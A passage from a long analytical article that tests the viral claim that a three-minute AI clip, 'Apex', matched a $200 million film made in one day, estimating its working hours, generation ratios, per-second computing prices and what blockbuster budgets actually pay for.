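Other critics objected that nobody can automate craft. One of Varma's followers replied that people would always appreciate effects made by human hands more than prompted ones. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and producer on *Rick and Morty*, told The New York Times she hadn't seen anything good yet: "It's all just garbage." TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* compared most AI clips to the first days of cinema, when people were excited to watch a train pull into a station. It dismissed the Cruise–Pitt fight as spectacle and favored an AI short by the Chinese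 director Jia Zhangke, who at least tried to tell a story.

Reese predicted that a person with Nolan's gifts would use the software and never claimed that it would supply the talent, so these critics may be right about the clips without having answered him. If anything, the preference for Jia's short supports Reese, since Jia is an established director working with the new tools. Craft is a stronger objection to the cost forecast when it requires paying many skilled people for a long time. That seems likely for a good two-hour film, at least for now, but how many people and how long are open questions. The field improved so much between 2024 and 2026 that a judgement that nothing good exists yet can quickly go out of date.

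The most hopeful view, which Dor shares, is that cheap tools will let new people make films. A few months before *Apex*, he told Creative Bloq that AI might well feel threatening to someone who can afford a €100,000 camera, but asked about "the kid in Congo or Pennsylvania" with $20 who wants to make a movie. Reese, who was otherwise gloomy, also wrote that Hollywood had long kept young and poor people away from "creative levers". Another of Varma's followers looked forward to a world without a queue of producers to beg or a casting couch. *Hollywood Needs AI*, a guest column in TheWrap, calls "kids at home on laptops" the next generation of Hollywood directors and predicts films made entirely with generative AI by the hundredth Academy Awards in 2028.

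The best reason to welcome the tools is that a teenager who could never have filmed a collapsing city can now put one in a short film, even if it contains errors such as misplaced palm trees. That benefit doesn't depend on blockbusters becoming free. Finding an audience is harder. Towson expected independent creators to get attention and creative satisfaction, but counted those trying to earn a living from their videos among the losers.

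Newcomers also had other ways into the film industry. Fortune (2026) described three directors with hits that spring who had built their followings online, including Curry Barker, whose live-action horror film *Obsession* cost $750,000. Barker had spent years making sketch comedy for YouTube. He had also made an earlier film for $800 and released it for free. Cheap equipment obviously helped him, but so did the years in which people got to know his work, which a video generator can't provide.

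Dor's plans suggest that he doesn't think cheap tools are enough. He told Creative Bloq that he preferred a mixture of AI and traditional filmmaking. Although he had told The Spectator that screen actors would soon be "a thing of the past", he still hoped to work with well-known actors, whose fees help to make films expensive.

### The argument later in 2026

The forecast persisted after the news about the two clips. In June, StreamingMeme mistook *Apex* for a full-length film and suggested that such rapid production could put pressure on traditional costs and lead to a flood of low-budget content. It advised executives to watch how quickly AI films improved in quality and "narrative complexity". A reader who believed that a complete feature already existed had no reason to ask whether the method could be extended from three minutes to two hours.

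A more substantial case was a film about the mysterious creator of Bitcoin, directed by Doug Liman and starring Pete Davidson. Its producers said it cost $70 million with AI and would have cost $300 million to make conventionally, according to TheWrap's *Doug Liman's AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood*. They pointed to the script's 200 locations, which AI could create without the crew traveling or building sets. People still worked on the film, including a lighting technician who would direct the lighting that AI added. But TheWrap expected that films made this way would need fewer set builders, smaller camera teams and fewer drivers.

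Many people didn't believe that the film would have cost $300 million without AI. The Popcast Brothers asked on social media how a film about bitcoin with Davidson in it could cost that much, and were shocked that it had cost $70 million even with AI. Their doubt is reasonable, because the $300 million is an estimate for a version nobody made. As with the Dor Brothers' $200 million, the people promoting the work chose the figure, and a higher one made the saving look larger. If the producers' figures are right, AI cut the cost by about three quarters, which would be remarkable, but the film still cost $70 million.

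At the other end of the scale, the filmmaker Ash Koosha made an AI feature that Prof G Media discussed under the title "The $2000 Movie". Its readers repeated much of the February debate in the comments. One argued that talk of job losses overlooked how the same tools made filmmaking more accessible and less dependent on gatekeepers. Another pointed out that Koosha, having shown he could make a feature without a camera, crew or set, planned to bring experienced department heads back for his next film. This complicates the forecast that costs would collapse, since he presumably thought they would improve the film, and they will expect to be paid.

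By December 2026 people were circulating an even shorter version of the argument, that a "random dude" with AI had outdone the studios. It is unclear who first made the claim or which film it referred to. Without knowing which film it was, nobody can check its length, its cost or whether anyone paid to see it.

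## Can a three-minute AI film be made in one day?

Three or four experienced people could probably have made a clip like *Apex* in one long day in February 2026 if they had already settled on the idea and the heroine's appearance. One person starting from nothing would have found it very hard. A studio can shorten the computer time by paying to generate many clips at once. Most of the work is watching clips, rejecting most of them and deciding what to ask for instead.

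The Dor Brothers described their usual method to reporters in 2025, and several filmmakers have since explained how they work with Seedance 2.0, so it is possible to estimate what the day would have involved.

### The production steps

The work starts with an idea, which the makers turn into a script and a list of shots. Dor told Thompson that an idea might come from a brainstorming session or from one team member, and that the team then developed it together and began testing. Makers often learn late whether the tools can show what they have planned. In *The Reflection Wouldn’t Walk Away*, Joel Comm describes making a two-minute mystery film in which he wanted a man to stop in front of some glass while his reflection kept walking. He never got the shot, despite a great many attempts, so he rewrote the scene to have another version of the man stand behind a glass door.

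The next job is to turn the shots into prompts. In 2025 the Dor Brothers gave a chatbot such as ChatGPT some basic instructions, then chose and edited the best of its suggestions. PJ Accetturo, who runs the AI advertising studio Genre.ai, also has chatbots convert his scripts into prompts. He asks for no more than five at a time to keep the quality high, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, and puts a detailed description of the scene into every one. The repetition is necessary because a generator doesn't retain what it produced for the previous shot.

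Some prompts are now very long. *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*, a newsletter Accetturo writes as pjace, reproduces one for a Viking feast. It describes the hall and each group of characters, specifies the camera, film stock and lighting, explains what people at the table are doing, and ends with a list of sounds. The director, Malik Zenger, described the shots he wanted and had the chatbot Claude write the technical instructions. When a prompt has a lot of dialogue, the characters tend to rush, so directors at Higgsfield, whose platform offers several video generators, wrote pauses between the lines.

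Most makers also prepare still images to keep faces and places consistent between shots. The Dor Brothers made theirs with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. A common type is the character sheet, which shows one person in costume from the front, back and side and in close-up. Kévin Mendiboure, a French director, made the short science fiction horror film *Catacombs* alone in a month. He said in Creative Bloq's *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026) that he had to update the sheets whenever his characters got injured or covered in alien substances. Places need similar images. For one Higgsfield episode, the directors generated five views of a museum and made separate versions for the characters' arrival, the battle and the climax. A film about a collapsing city would presumably need images of its streets before and after the collapse.

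At this stage the makers decide what everything looks like, and their mistakes carry over into the video. Mendiboure found that a weak start frame, the still image that a clip starts from, made the characters look artificial. Zenger had to blur the tiny faces in the full-length views on his character sheets because they otherwise came out exaggerated and cartoonish in the video. Poor or missing references can also cause the best-known fault of AI films, in which a character's face or clothes change between shots.

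The generator then turns the prompt and images into a clip. To save money, Mendiboure tried each prompt in Seedance's fast, low-resolution mode until it worked, then generated several versions in high quality. Many attempts are nearly right but contain errors. Comm complained of a jacket that changed colour, a camera that drifted the wrong way, and clips that were usable at second twelve and "hot trash" at second thirteen. Objects may pass through one another or break before anything hits them.

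Someone has to watch all these clips and choose among them, which took Comm far more time than requesting them. Wrong physics is often easy to see, especially in slow motion, but flat acting can spoil a scene with no obvious errors. Comm cut dialogue he loved because no version of it sounded right. Mendiboure had more trouble with calm conversations than with fights, partly because the generator often put the camera on the wrong side of the speakers, which confuses viewers about who is facing whom. *Apex* would have avoided much of this difficulty if it was mostly action and destruction, as the descriptions suggest.

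Unplanned results can be useful too. Mendiboure asked for a profile shot of a man confessing his guilt and got an extreme close-up from above. He found it much more moving, so he kept it and changed his shot list.

Editing usually happens alongside generation, because a good clip may not fit the ones around it. Zenger put each new shot into the film immediately and checked its lighting and continuity. If a fight had left tables overturned, he took a screenshot and used it as a reference for the next shot, so the tables stayed where they were. The editor also decides how long to hold each shot and in what order the audience learns things. At the end, Higgsfield's editors matched the colours of the clips and added film grain and a slight glow to make them look less digital.

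Seedance 2.0 generates speech, sound effects and music together with the picture. This saves a lot of work, but each clip has its own soundtrack, so the editor still has to make the clips sound like one film. A character's voice can also change between clips. Higgsfield's directors reduced these changes by including a short description of each voice in every prompt. According to pjace, a director who wants a better performance can record an actor and have Seedance match the character's face to the recording.

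The last step is upscaling, in which another program enlarges the picture and fills in detail that the original lacks. The makers decide how large the picture needs to be and whether the added detail looks natural, since too much can make skin look waxy or fine patterns shimmer. For a clip on X, which many people watch on a phone, this step can be brief or unnecessary.

### What Seedance 2.0 and its rivals changed

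One 15-second Seedance 2.0 clip can contain several shots, so a single successful generation might provide three five-second shots that already match. The model also accepts more kinds of reference material than its rivals. ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), lists 22 combinations of tasks and reference materials, and reports that the model supports 20 of them, while the best of three rivals supports 13.

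The bigger improvement for people working quickly was more usable clips. ByteDance had experts score clips from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 3 or more as usable. In tests using only text prompts, 98% of Seedance 2.0's clips had usable motion, compared with 83% for Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and 67% for Google's Veo 3.1.

A film may need clips that are better than usable. If a director accepts only scores of 4 or more, 67% of Seedance's clips pass for motion, 62% for looks and 51% for following the prompt. If these scores were independent, only about one clip in five would pass on all three. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a clip that is good in one way is often good in others. In practice, Higgsfield's directors kept close to one in five, picking the best three or four cuts from every 20 generations.

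ByteDance designed this test and had an interest in the result. Some independent support comes from Arena, a website where people vote between two clips without knowing which models made them. In April 2026, Seedance 2.0 had a text-to-video score of 1450, and Veo 3.1 was next with 1371. This gap means that voters would prefer Seedance about 61% of the time, a much smaller lead than ByteDance's own figures suggest.

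It also had limits that matter for a film like *Apex*. When it animated a still image, its motion averaged 2.87 out of 5 in everyday scenes that test how things react physically, which is below the threshold for usable. Viewers of *Apex* complained about this sort of error. ByteDance's researchers also reported small deformations, visual noise, distorted audio and lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers. The model still had difficulty keeping several characters consistent and rendering text accurately.

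Of the tasks that used reference material, the model did worst at extending an existing clip. It scored 1.93 out of 3 for following instructions on this task, compared with 2.78 for Veo 3.1, although Veo could extend only clips it had made itself. Anyone who wanted three minutes of reliable footage in February was therefore better off cutting together many short clips than repeatedly extending one.

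Resolution depended on the tool. The researchers reported that Seedance 2.0's native output was 480p or 720p (480 or 720 rows of pixels), below the 1,080 rows of an ordinary high-definition film. Everypixel's *Seedance 2.0, That Went Viral, Got Sued, and Came Back on Top* (2026) put the limit at 1,080 rows, which may include upscaling, and noted that Kling could produce 4K. Seedance 2.0 also had a 4K version by June, according to Artlist's *Seedance 2.0* (2026).

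The work has become easier since the Dor Brothers made *Apex* in February. According to ByteDance, Seedance 2.5 generates longer clips and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips as references. Users can extend a clip several times and change what happens at a particular second without regenerating the whole clip. ByteDance still listed complex motion and interactions among several characters as weaknesses.

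### The generation ratio

The generation ratio is the number of seconds of video the makers generate for each second in the finished film. If they generate 200 seconds and keep 10, the ratio is 20. This ratio affects the length of the working day more than anything else does, because somebody has to request and watch all the extra footage.

The ratio of generated footage to finished film varies widely. *AI Filmmaking*, a guide by invideo, which sells AI video tools, describes a three-minute animated episode whose makers generated 164 clips and used 41. They kept about five seconds of each 15-second clip they used, so the ratio was about 14. Higgsfield's three or four cuts from every 20 generations would give a ratio of 15 to 20 if those cuts were also about five seconds long.

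Accetturo needed more attempts for a 2025 advertisement for the company Kalshi. He generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 he wanted to keep, or 20 to 27 for each one he kept. If he trimmed the clips he kept, as editors nearly always do, the ratio of footage generated to footage used would be even higher.

Ambitious films can need far more footage. Westfield's *The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) reported that Higgsfield generated around 100 hours of video for the 95-minute *Hell Grind*, or about 63 minutes of video for each minute of film. That ratio may understate the work in the hardest scenes. According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations, and each prompt produced about 15 seconds. The ratio for those 25 minutes would then be about 160 to 1, unless many of the generations were shorter.

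For *Apex*, 20 is a reasonable estimate of the ratio of generated to used footage if the makers are experienced and accept some mistakes, and 63 is reasonable if they are much harder to please. At a ratio of 20, they would generate 3,600 seconds of footage for the three-minute film, or 240 clips of 15 seconds. At a ratio of 63, they would generate 11,340 seconds, or 756 clips. Dor told Thompson in 2025 that his studio sometimes tried hundreds of versions before a video was complete, which is consistent with either number.

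The palm trees in New York suggest the lower ratio is closer to the truth. Someone willing to generate 63 seconds of footage for every second of film would probably have replaced them.

### How many hours and people it takes

Reports of how long Seedance 2.0 takes to generate a clip differ widely. Everypixel, which sells access to the model, put it at 1 to 1.5 minutes in April 2026. Mendiboure said his generations took 8 to 18 minutes at times. Busy servers, longer clips or higher quality settings could explain much of the difference. The table shows the total waiting time if the makers generate clips one at a time or ten at a time.

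| Clips for a three-minute film | 1.5 minutes per clip | 8 minutes per clip | 18 minutes per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 (ratio of 20), one at a time | 6 hours | 32 hours | 72 hours |
| 240 (ratio of 20), ten at once | 36 minutes | 3.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 756 (ratio of 63), one at a time | 18.9 hours | 100.8 hours | 226.8 hours |
| 756 (ratio of 63), ten at once | 1.9 hours | 10.1 hours | 22.7 hours |

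If each clip takes 8 minutes or more to generate, nobody can make the film in a day by generating clips one at a time. Generating ten at once would fit all the waiting within 24 hours, even in the worst case. A company with several staff and paid accounts could plausibly do that, but there is no information on how many clips the Dor Brothers generated at once.

Makers can't generate everything in parallel, however. Zenger needed a finished shot of the overturned tables before he could generate the next view of the same room. Shots in different places don't depend on one another this way, so a trailer that jumps around a collapsing city suits parallel work much better than a long scene in one room.

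Watching every clip once at normal speed takes one hour for 240 clips and a little over three hours for 756. The makers also compare clips, work out what went wrong and rewrite prompts. If all this, including the viewing, takes an average of two minutes per clip, it comes to 8 hours for 240 clips and about 25 hours for 756. Editing, sound and colour might add another five hours for a film of 36 five-second shots, bringing the total to about 13 hours of human work for 240 clips and 30 for 756.

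The two minutes and the five hours are guesses, but Mendiboure's figures provide a check on them. He spent 242 hours on *Catacombs* and generated 3,229 images and videos, or 4.5 minutes per generation with all work included. At that rate, 240 clips would take 18 hours and 756 clips about 57. These totals would be somewhat low for a film that also needs a lot of new reference images. On the other hand, Mendiboure was making a story with difficult dialogue, which *Apex* doesn't seem to have been.

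A three-minute film takes roughly 13 to 18 hours of human work at a ratio of 20. Two people could do that in a normal working day if nothing went wrong, and a third would give them some room for error. One person would need most of the 24 hours. At a ratio of 63, the work takes 30 to 57 hours, or four to six people working about eight to ten hours each. The Dor Brothers' small full-time team and its freelancers could have managed even this if most of them worked on *Apex*.

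Adding people doesn't speed up the work proportionally. Four or five directors can generate different scenes at the same time, as they did at Higgsfield, but they need to agree on how everything looks, and a lead editor still has to assemble the film. A single difficult shot can also disrupt the schedule. Mendiboure spent almost ten hours on a transition involving a helicopter that lasts about ten seconds. A team with a one-day deadline would have to drop a shot like that or accept mistakes in it.

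### Other films made quickly

People have made short AI films in about a day, though the examples don't match *Apex* exactly. The table includes some slower productions for comparison. All the production times come from the makers or from companies selling the tools.

| Film | Length | Who made it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comm's mystery | About 2 minutes | One person | A whole day |
| Gabe Michael's contest film | 1 to 4 minutes allowed | One person | Under 16 hours |
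| A promotional film described by invideo | 2 minutes | People working with several AI agents | 3 days |
| *The Good Guy*, by the Dor Brothers | 15 minutes | Three people | Under 7 days |
| *Simulation*, by DAJAI.IO | 7 minutes | One person | About two months |

Comm's film is the best evidence of what one person can do in a day, because he describes the day's failures in detail and isn't selling a one-day service. He worked without a script, mostly with Kling, and changed the story whenever the tools couldn't produce what he wanted. He doesn't pretend the film is any good. *Apex* is about 50% longer and seems to have far more elaborate images, so one person would probably have needed more than a day to make it.

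It was possible to make a short AI film in under a day before Seedance 2.0. In *How to make an entire SHORT FILM with AI*, Gabe Michael describes entering a competition run by Runway, which makes video generators. Entrants had 48 hours to make a film of one to four minutes that included elements from a set list. Michael finished in under 16 hours with six AI tools and video editing software. Newer generators have therefore mainly improved what people can make in a day.

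*The Good Guy* is the closest comparison because it comes from the same studio. Its three makers finished a little more than two minutes of film per day. At that pace *Apex* would have taken them almost a day and a half, so four or five people could have finished it in about a day. Higgsfield set a similar target for *Hell Grind* of 2.5 usable minutes a day for each team, according to a summary of the company's video diary in Video Highlight's *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*. That was only a target, but professionals seem to have considered it achievable.

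By autumn 2026, at least one company was selling films made at about this speed. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Shortical's AI-based short films could become a $100M business* that Shortical, a Tel Aviv company with more than 110 employees, makes AI short films in as little as a day. It specialises in series for phones, with episodes of one to three minutes. A series can presumably reuse characters and locations across episodes, which would make each episode much faster to produce than a standalone film.

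A film made by one person with inexpensive subscriptions can still take a lot of time. In *How I Made a Blockbuster AI Short Film on a $125/Month Subscription*, DAJAI.IO, a hip-hop artist from Las Vegas, reports spending only $200 on the seven-minute film *Simulation*, but that spending covered two months.

### What "one day" may leave out

Makers can honestly give very different production times for the same film, depending on when they start counting. Comm had kept his idea as a one-line note in his phone for more than a year before he made the film. Mendiboure had come up with *Catacombs* ten years earlier. There is more reason to count the time spent finishing a script or testing a character design beforehand than the years since the first idea, because that preparation saves hours of work on the day.

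Design alone can easily take a day. In a five-day project described by invideo, the makers spent the first day on the cast, costumes, locations and general look. By the end of the second day they had 45 seconds of finished film. At that speed, three minutes would have taken four days after the design work. Mendiboure needed several days and hundreds of images and generations just for the sets of *Catacombs*.

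If the Dor Brothers had done this work beforehand, perhaps for one of the eight scripts Dor already had, making three minutes of elaborate footage in a day would still be fast. But a client who wanted a new story with a new heroine would wait longer than a day.

Accetturo wrote that he no longer likes the "made this in a few days" narrative, because a major studio had just asked his company for an advertisement on that schedule. He admitted that his company can sometimes meet it.

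## What the $200 million figure compares

The $200 million figure compares the look of three minutes of video with the cost of a whole film. Adjusting for length alone reduces it to about $5 million. *Apex* probably cost a few thousand dollars, which is still remarkably little for what it showed. But much of a $200 million budget pays for things that a three-minute clip with an invented heroine doesn't have.

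### What a production budget pays for

Film accountants usually divide a budget into four parts. "Above the line" costs are the story rights and the fees of the writers, producers, director and leading actors. "Below the line" costs are those of the shoot, such as crew, sets, locations, costumes, equipment, extras, travel and catering. The third part is post-production, which turns the footage into a finished film. The fourth covers other costs, including insurance, lawyers, accountants and interest on loans.

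In *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, Stephen Follows compared 107 budgets, some of them leaked, from tiny independent films to studio blockbusters. Above-the-line costs made up 16 to 26% of the budget, the shoot 56 to 74%, post-production 7 to 13% and everything else 1 to 8%. The shoot's share was highest in the biggest films, which spend proportionally more on sets and locations and less on cameras and lighting. Ordinary insurance was around 1%, or $2 million on a $200 million film.

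Itemised blockbuster budgets rarely become public, and the most useful examples are more than twenty years old. Mail & Guardian's *How to finance a blockbuster* (2004) broke down the $200 million cost of *Spider-Man 2*, relying partly on industry gossip. *Terminator 3*, released a year earlier, is better documented. Slate put its budget at $187.3 million, which made it the most expensive independently produced film at the time.

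| Item | *Spider-Man 2* | *Terminator 3* |
|---|---|---|
| Story rights | $20 million | $19.5 million |
| Script | $10 million | $5.2 million |
| Producers | $15 million | $10 million |
| Director | $10 million | $5 million |
| Cast | $30 million | $35 million |
| Crew, sets, locations and other shooting costs | $45 million | $58 million |
| Visual effects | $65 million | $20 million |
| Music | $5 million | $2 million |
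| Other post-production | Not separate | $4 million |
| Other costs | Not separate | $33.6 million |
| Stated total | $200 million | $187.3 million |

The *Terminator 3* items add up to about $5 million more than the stated total, so any shares calculated from them are approximate. The *Spider-Man 2* budget would be well over $300 million in today's money.

Several of the largest items have little to do with how hard the film was to make. The *Terminator 3* producers had to buy the rights to the series. According to the Mail & Guardian, Tobey Maguire's fee rose from $4 million for the first *Spider-Man* to $17 million for the second because the first had been a huge hit and the studio wanted him back. Slate reported that Arnold Schwarzenegger's contract for *Terminator 3* required at least ten days of publicity work, and that the film's legal and accounting budget was $2 million.

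More recent totals come from Britain, where studios set up a separate company for each film to claim a government rebate on their spending there. These companies have to file accounts, which Sylt (2026) used in *Universal beat Disney as Hollywood's maker of the most expensive movie* to calculate that *Jurassic World Dominion* cost $658.8 million. The company's own staff accounted for only $36.2 million of this, but that excludes freelancers, who often make up most of a film crew. Part of the total came from pandemic delays, when filming stopped but Universal kept paying for soundstages, leased equipment and security guards. The latest film in the series, *Jurassic World Rebirth*, cost $254.2 million, which is closer to the Dor Brothers' $200 million figure.

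Accidents and changes of mind can add a great deal to a film's cost. A fire at Pinewood Studios damaged important sets for Disney's *Snow White*, which also needed extensive reshoots. The film cost $336.5 million, or $271.6 million after the British rebate, according to No Film School's *Disney's Snow White Debacle Cost the Studio $170 Million*.

The press could report either of those totals as the budget of *Snow White*, because there is no standard way to treat rebates. Studios also tend to understate what they spend. When Follows obtained internal figures for 29 Hollywood films that cost more than $100 million each, the real budgets averaged 12.5% more than the ones on Wikipedia. In *No-one knows how much movies cost to make anymore*, Follows found reported costs for the low-budget science fiction film *Monsters* ranging from $15,000 to about half a million dollars, or possibly more. He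 observed that some producers exaggerate a budget to make a film seem more substantial, while others understate it to seem resourceful. The *Apex* post gave both impressions by claiming that a $200 million movie had been made in one day.

Marketing adds to these costs. The Mail & Guardian put advertising and cinema prints for *Spider-Man 2* at another $75 million. For the 29 films Follows studied, marketing averaged $121.1 million on an average production budget of $150.6 million. A studio that makes a film for $200 million may therefore spend $300 million or more in total.

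### The share that goes on visual effects

After *Apex* came out, a claim circulated online that visual effects take 20 to 25% of a blockbuster's budget. That is a reasonable middle value, but films vary too much for it to be a rule. Effects took 32.5% of the budget for *Spider-Man 2*, but only about 11% for *Terminator 3* and the 2003 *Tomb Raider* sequel.

Official support for a figure near 20% is weaker than it looks. The UK government's *Call for evidence on the visual effects industry* repeated an industry claim that productions spend 80% of their budget in Britain and the other 20% abroad, often on visual effects. But British tax relief covered only 80% of a film's qualifying costs at the time, so producers had a reason to move about 20% of the work abroad whatever their effects cost, and effects are easy to move.

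Follows found that post-production takes 7 to 13%, which also seems to conflict with an effects share of 20% or more. Many of his films probably had few effects, and some producers may have counted effects under another heading.

If AI had made the effects 90% cheaper, *Spider-Man 2* would still have cost $141.5 million and *Terminator 3* about $169 million.

### Correcting for length

A 120-minute film with a $200 million budget costs about $1.67 million a minute, so three minutes of it cost $5 million. The Dor Brothers' figure was therefore 40 times too high for the length of film they released, even if every second looked as expensive as they said.

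The $5 million figure is a rough correction and could be too high or too low. It may be too low because trailers are full of a film's most expensive shots. The Mail & Guardian noted that a computer-generated tidal wave sweeping through New York dominated the trailer for *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Apex* shows much the same kind of spectacle. Cheaper scenes of people talking in rooms lower a film's average cost per minute but take up little of the trailer. A trailer may also show a large set for only two seconds, but the studio still has to build it.

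However, many costs don't depend on length. A studio pays about the same for the rights to a famous character whether the film lasts 90 minutes or 150, and the same is largely true of a star's fee. *Apex* had neither, so it makes little sense to assign it a three-minute share of Tobey Maguire's fee.

Some of a film's budget never reaches the screen. The Los Angeles Times' *$78 million of red ink?* reports, from accounting records the newspaper obtained, that the makers of *Sahara* spent more than $2 million staging a 46-second plane crash. The director cut the scene because it didn't work in the film.

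A fairer comparison would be with what an effects company would charge for similar shots. According to the Mail & Guardian, the two *Matrix* sequels had more than 3,000 effects shots, which cost more than $100 million in total, or roughly $33,000 each. At that price, 36 five-second shots would cost $1.2 million, or perhaps $2 million today. Shots in action trailers are usually shorter, and 90 two-second shots would cost $3 million even at the old price. The average covers small repairs as well as whole computer-generated scenes, so shots of collapsing cities would probably cost more.

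It seems likely, then, that making the pictures in *Apex* conventionally would have cost a few million dollars.

### The price of a generated second

ByteDance charges for Seedance 2.0 by the token, a unit of computing work. According to Pika's *Seedance 2.5*, a page from a company that resells ByteDance's models, the number of tokens is the video's width times its height in pixels, times the frames per second, times the length in seconds, divided by 1,024. One second of 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames per second therefore uses 21,600 tokens. At the rate TechNode reported, 46 yuan per million tokens, that costs just under one yuan, or the $0.14 mentioned earlier.

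The Dor Brothers may not have been able to buy at that price. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported in early March that direct access was still limited to ByteDance and an initial group of invited companies. Prices elsewhere were similar or higher. In Segmind's *How Filmmakers Use Seedance 2.0 to Automate 90% Workflow in 2026* (2026), another reseller gave an example of an eight-second clip that cost $1.21, about $0.15 a second. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Higgsfield charged $0.30 a second, or $0.24 for a faster version of the model.

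Higher-resolution video costs more to generate. At the rates in Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*, a second costs about $0.16 at 720p, $0.40 at 1080p and just over $0.80 in 4K. Google lists its standard Veo 3.1 model at $0.40 a second, or $0.60 in 4K, while its cheaper versions start at $0.05.

The price of a given model tends to fall. In 2025 Google cut the price of Veo 3 from $0.75 to $0.40 a second and Veo 3 Fast from $0.40 to $0.15, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. But a newer model can cost more than the one it replaces. CometAPI, also a reseller, reports that ByteDance's international price for a five-second 720p clip from Seedance 2.5 is $1.156, or about $0.23 a second. If the user supplies reference video, the same five seconds cost up to $4.84, or about $0.97 a second.

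The best real example of a high price is *Hell Grind*. Higgsfield reportedly spent about $400,000 on computing to generate roughly 100 hours of footage for it, or about $1.11 per second. At Higgsfield's retail price of $0.30 per second, the same footage would have cost $108,000. The difference may come from higher resolution, reference video, still images or upscaling, all of which a polished film needs.

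None of these services refunds customers for bad takes. Pika charges only for "successful runs", but these presumably include runs that produce clear footage with a mistake in it, such as a palm tree in Manhattan.

The prices may also leave out costs that other people bear. A reader of Prof G Media objected that developers had taken training material without paying, and estimated, very uncertainly, that creating or licensing it would cost $5 billion to $30 billion. If the courts make developers pay for licences, they will probably pass some of the cost on to people who generate videos.

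### What *Apex* probably cost

The Dor Brothers have not published their spending on *Apex*, so any figure for it is an estimate. The calculation itself is simple:

Cost = finished seconds × generation ratio × price per generated second + labour

*Apex* lasts about 180 seconds. The table gives the computing cost at three generation ratios, using the prices above. No production in the previous section achieved a ratio as low as 5, so that ratio represents a very lucky or undemanding team. Ratios of 20 and 63 match the earlier estimate of working hours.

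| Price used | Per second | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p, Google | $0.10 | $90 | $360 | $1,134 |
| Seedance 2.0 in China, TechNode | $0.14 | $126 | $504 | $1,588 |
| Seedance 2.0 at 720p, Segmind | $0.15 | $135 | $540 | $1,701 |
| Seedance 2.5 at 720p, CometAPI | $0.23 | $207 | $828 | $2,608 |
| Seedance 2.0 through Higgsfield | $0.30 | $270 | $1,080 | $3,402 |
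| Veo 3.1 standard, Google | $0.40 | $360 | $1,440 | $4,536 |
| *Hell Grind* computing costs | $1.11 | $999 | $3,996 | $12,587 |

Seedance 2.5 didn't exist in February, so its row shows what a similar clip would cost to generate now. For *Apex*, $135 is a reasonable low estimate and about $12,600 is a high one.

Wages cost more than computing unless the team is very demanding. Three people working eight hours at $50 an hour would earn $1,200, which brings the low case to about $1,300. In the high case, six people working ten hours at $100 an hour would earn $6,000, for a total of about $18,600. A middle case with a ratio of 20, Higgsfield's price and three people earning $75 an hour comes to about $2,900. The hourly rates are assumptions, and a Berlin studio that uses freelancers might pay more or less.

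The middle case is probably closest to the truth if the work really took one day. It is in line with Genre.ai's Kalshi advertisement, which cost less than $2,000 according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*. The high case is harder to believe, since the Dor Brothers offer projects from $15,000 and would lose money on the smallest ones if three minutes regularly cost them $18,600. But if the same three people had spent the previous week on the script, the heroine and the storyboards, their wages would add $9,000 to the middle case.

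Makers of AI films often leave wages out of the costs they report. Ash Koosha's 74-minute feature *Dreams of Violets* cost $2,000, or about $27 per finished minute, but that covers only software subscriptions and computing, according to Prof G Media. Koosha also worked on the film for roughly three months and voiced every character. At $75 an hour, three months of full-time work would have added about $39,000.

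Thirty-six conventional effects shots might cost about $2 million, and even the highest estimate for *Apex* is less than 1% of that. The Dor Brothers could have advertised it as a $2 million effects sequence made for far less and had a good case.

### What a generator can take out of the budget

A video generator most obviously replaces visual effects and the physical work of putting things in front of a camera. For *Apartment*, an hour-long horror film by the South Korean company CJ ENM, the cast performed on a green-screen stage for four days, and AI tools generated every room, hallway and view from a window. This account comes from Google Cloud, which supplied the tools and has an interest in making them look good. The producers still needed actors and a crew to film them, but they didn't need to build or rent an apartment.

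AI is already replacing some of this work in larger productions. Prof G Media lists crowd scenes, set extensions, background footage and visual effects. In Segmind's example, a junior artist might spend two or three days before the shoot making a rough animated version of a scene for the director and camera crew to discuss, while an AI generator made a usable version in minutes. This saves on planning, but the production still has to pay for the finished shot.

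Higgsfield generated the pictures for *Hell Grind* with AI but hired a human screenwriter, and Semafor considered the writing the film's strongest point. A chatbot can write a script for almost nothing, but Higgsfield evidently thought a person would do it better, even though it had good reason to show off what AI could do.

The table sorts the main items in a budget by what a generator can do to them now.

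| Budget item | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Built sets, locations and extras | Mostly replaces | The generator can create places and crowds |
| Visual effects | Mostly replaces in simple shots, reduces in difficult ones | Artists still have to correct errors and match shots |
| Cameras, lighting and shooting crew | Replaces in a fully generated film, otherwise reduces | Filming real actors still needs a crew |
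| Unknown actors | Replaces or reduces | Some AI films still use human voices or performances |
| Reshoots | Reduces | The makers can regenerate a scene, but must pay for new attempts |
| Editing, sound and music | Reduces | The generator supplies sound, but people choose and combine it |
| Insurance | Reduces | A smaller shoot has fewer people and less equipment to insure |
| Story rights and famous actors | Leaves alone | Their owners or agents set the price |
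| Script, director and producers | Mostly leaves alone | Someone still has to decide what the film should be |
| Lawyers and accountants | Leaves alone | Contracts remain, and AI raises new copyright questions |

Applying this to *Spider-Man 2* gives a rough idea of the limit. If a generator had eliminated the $65 million for effects and the $45 million for the shoot, the film would still have cost $90 million, plus the pay of anyone who generated and checked the footage. Replacing Maguire and the rest of the cast with invented people would have cut the $90 million to $60 million, which covers the character, the script, the producers, the director and the music.

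A filmmaker using AI can also avoid most of that $60 million by writing an original story, rather than making a *Spider-Man* film, and directing it without a large fee. Filmmakers using cameras have always been able to do the same.

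## From a short clip to a full-length film

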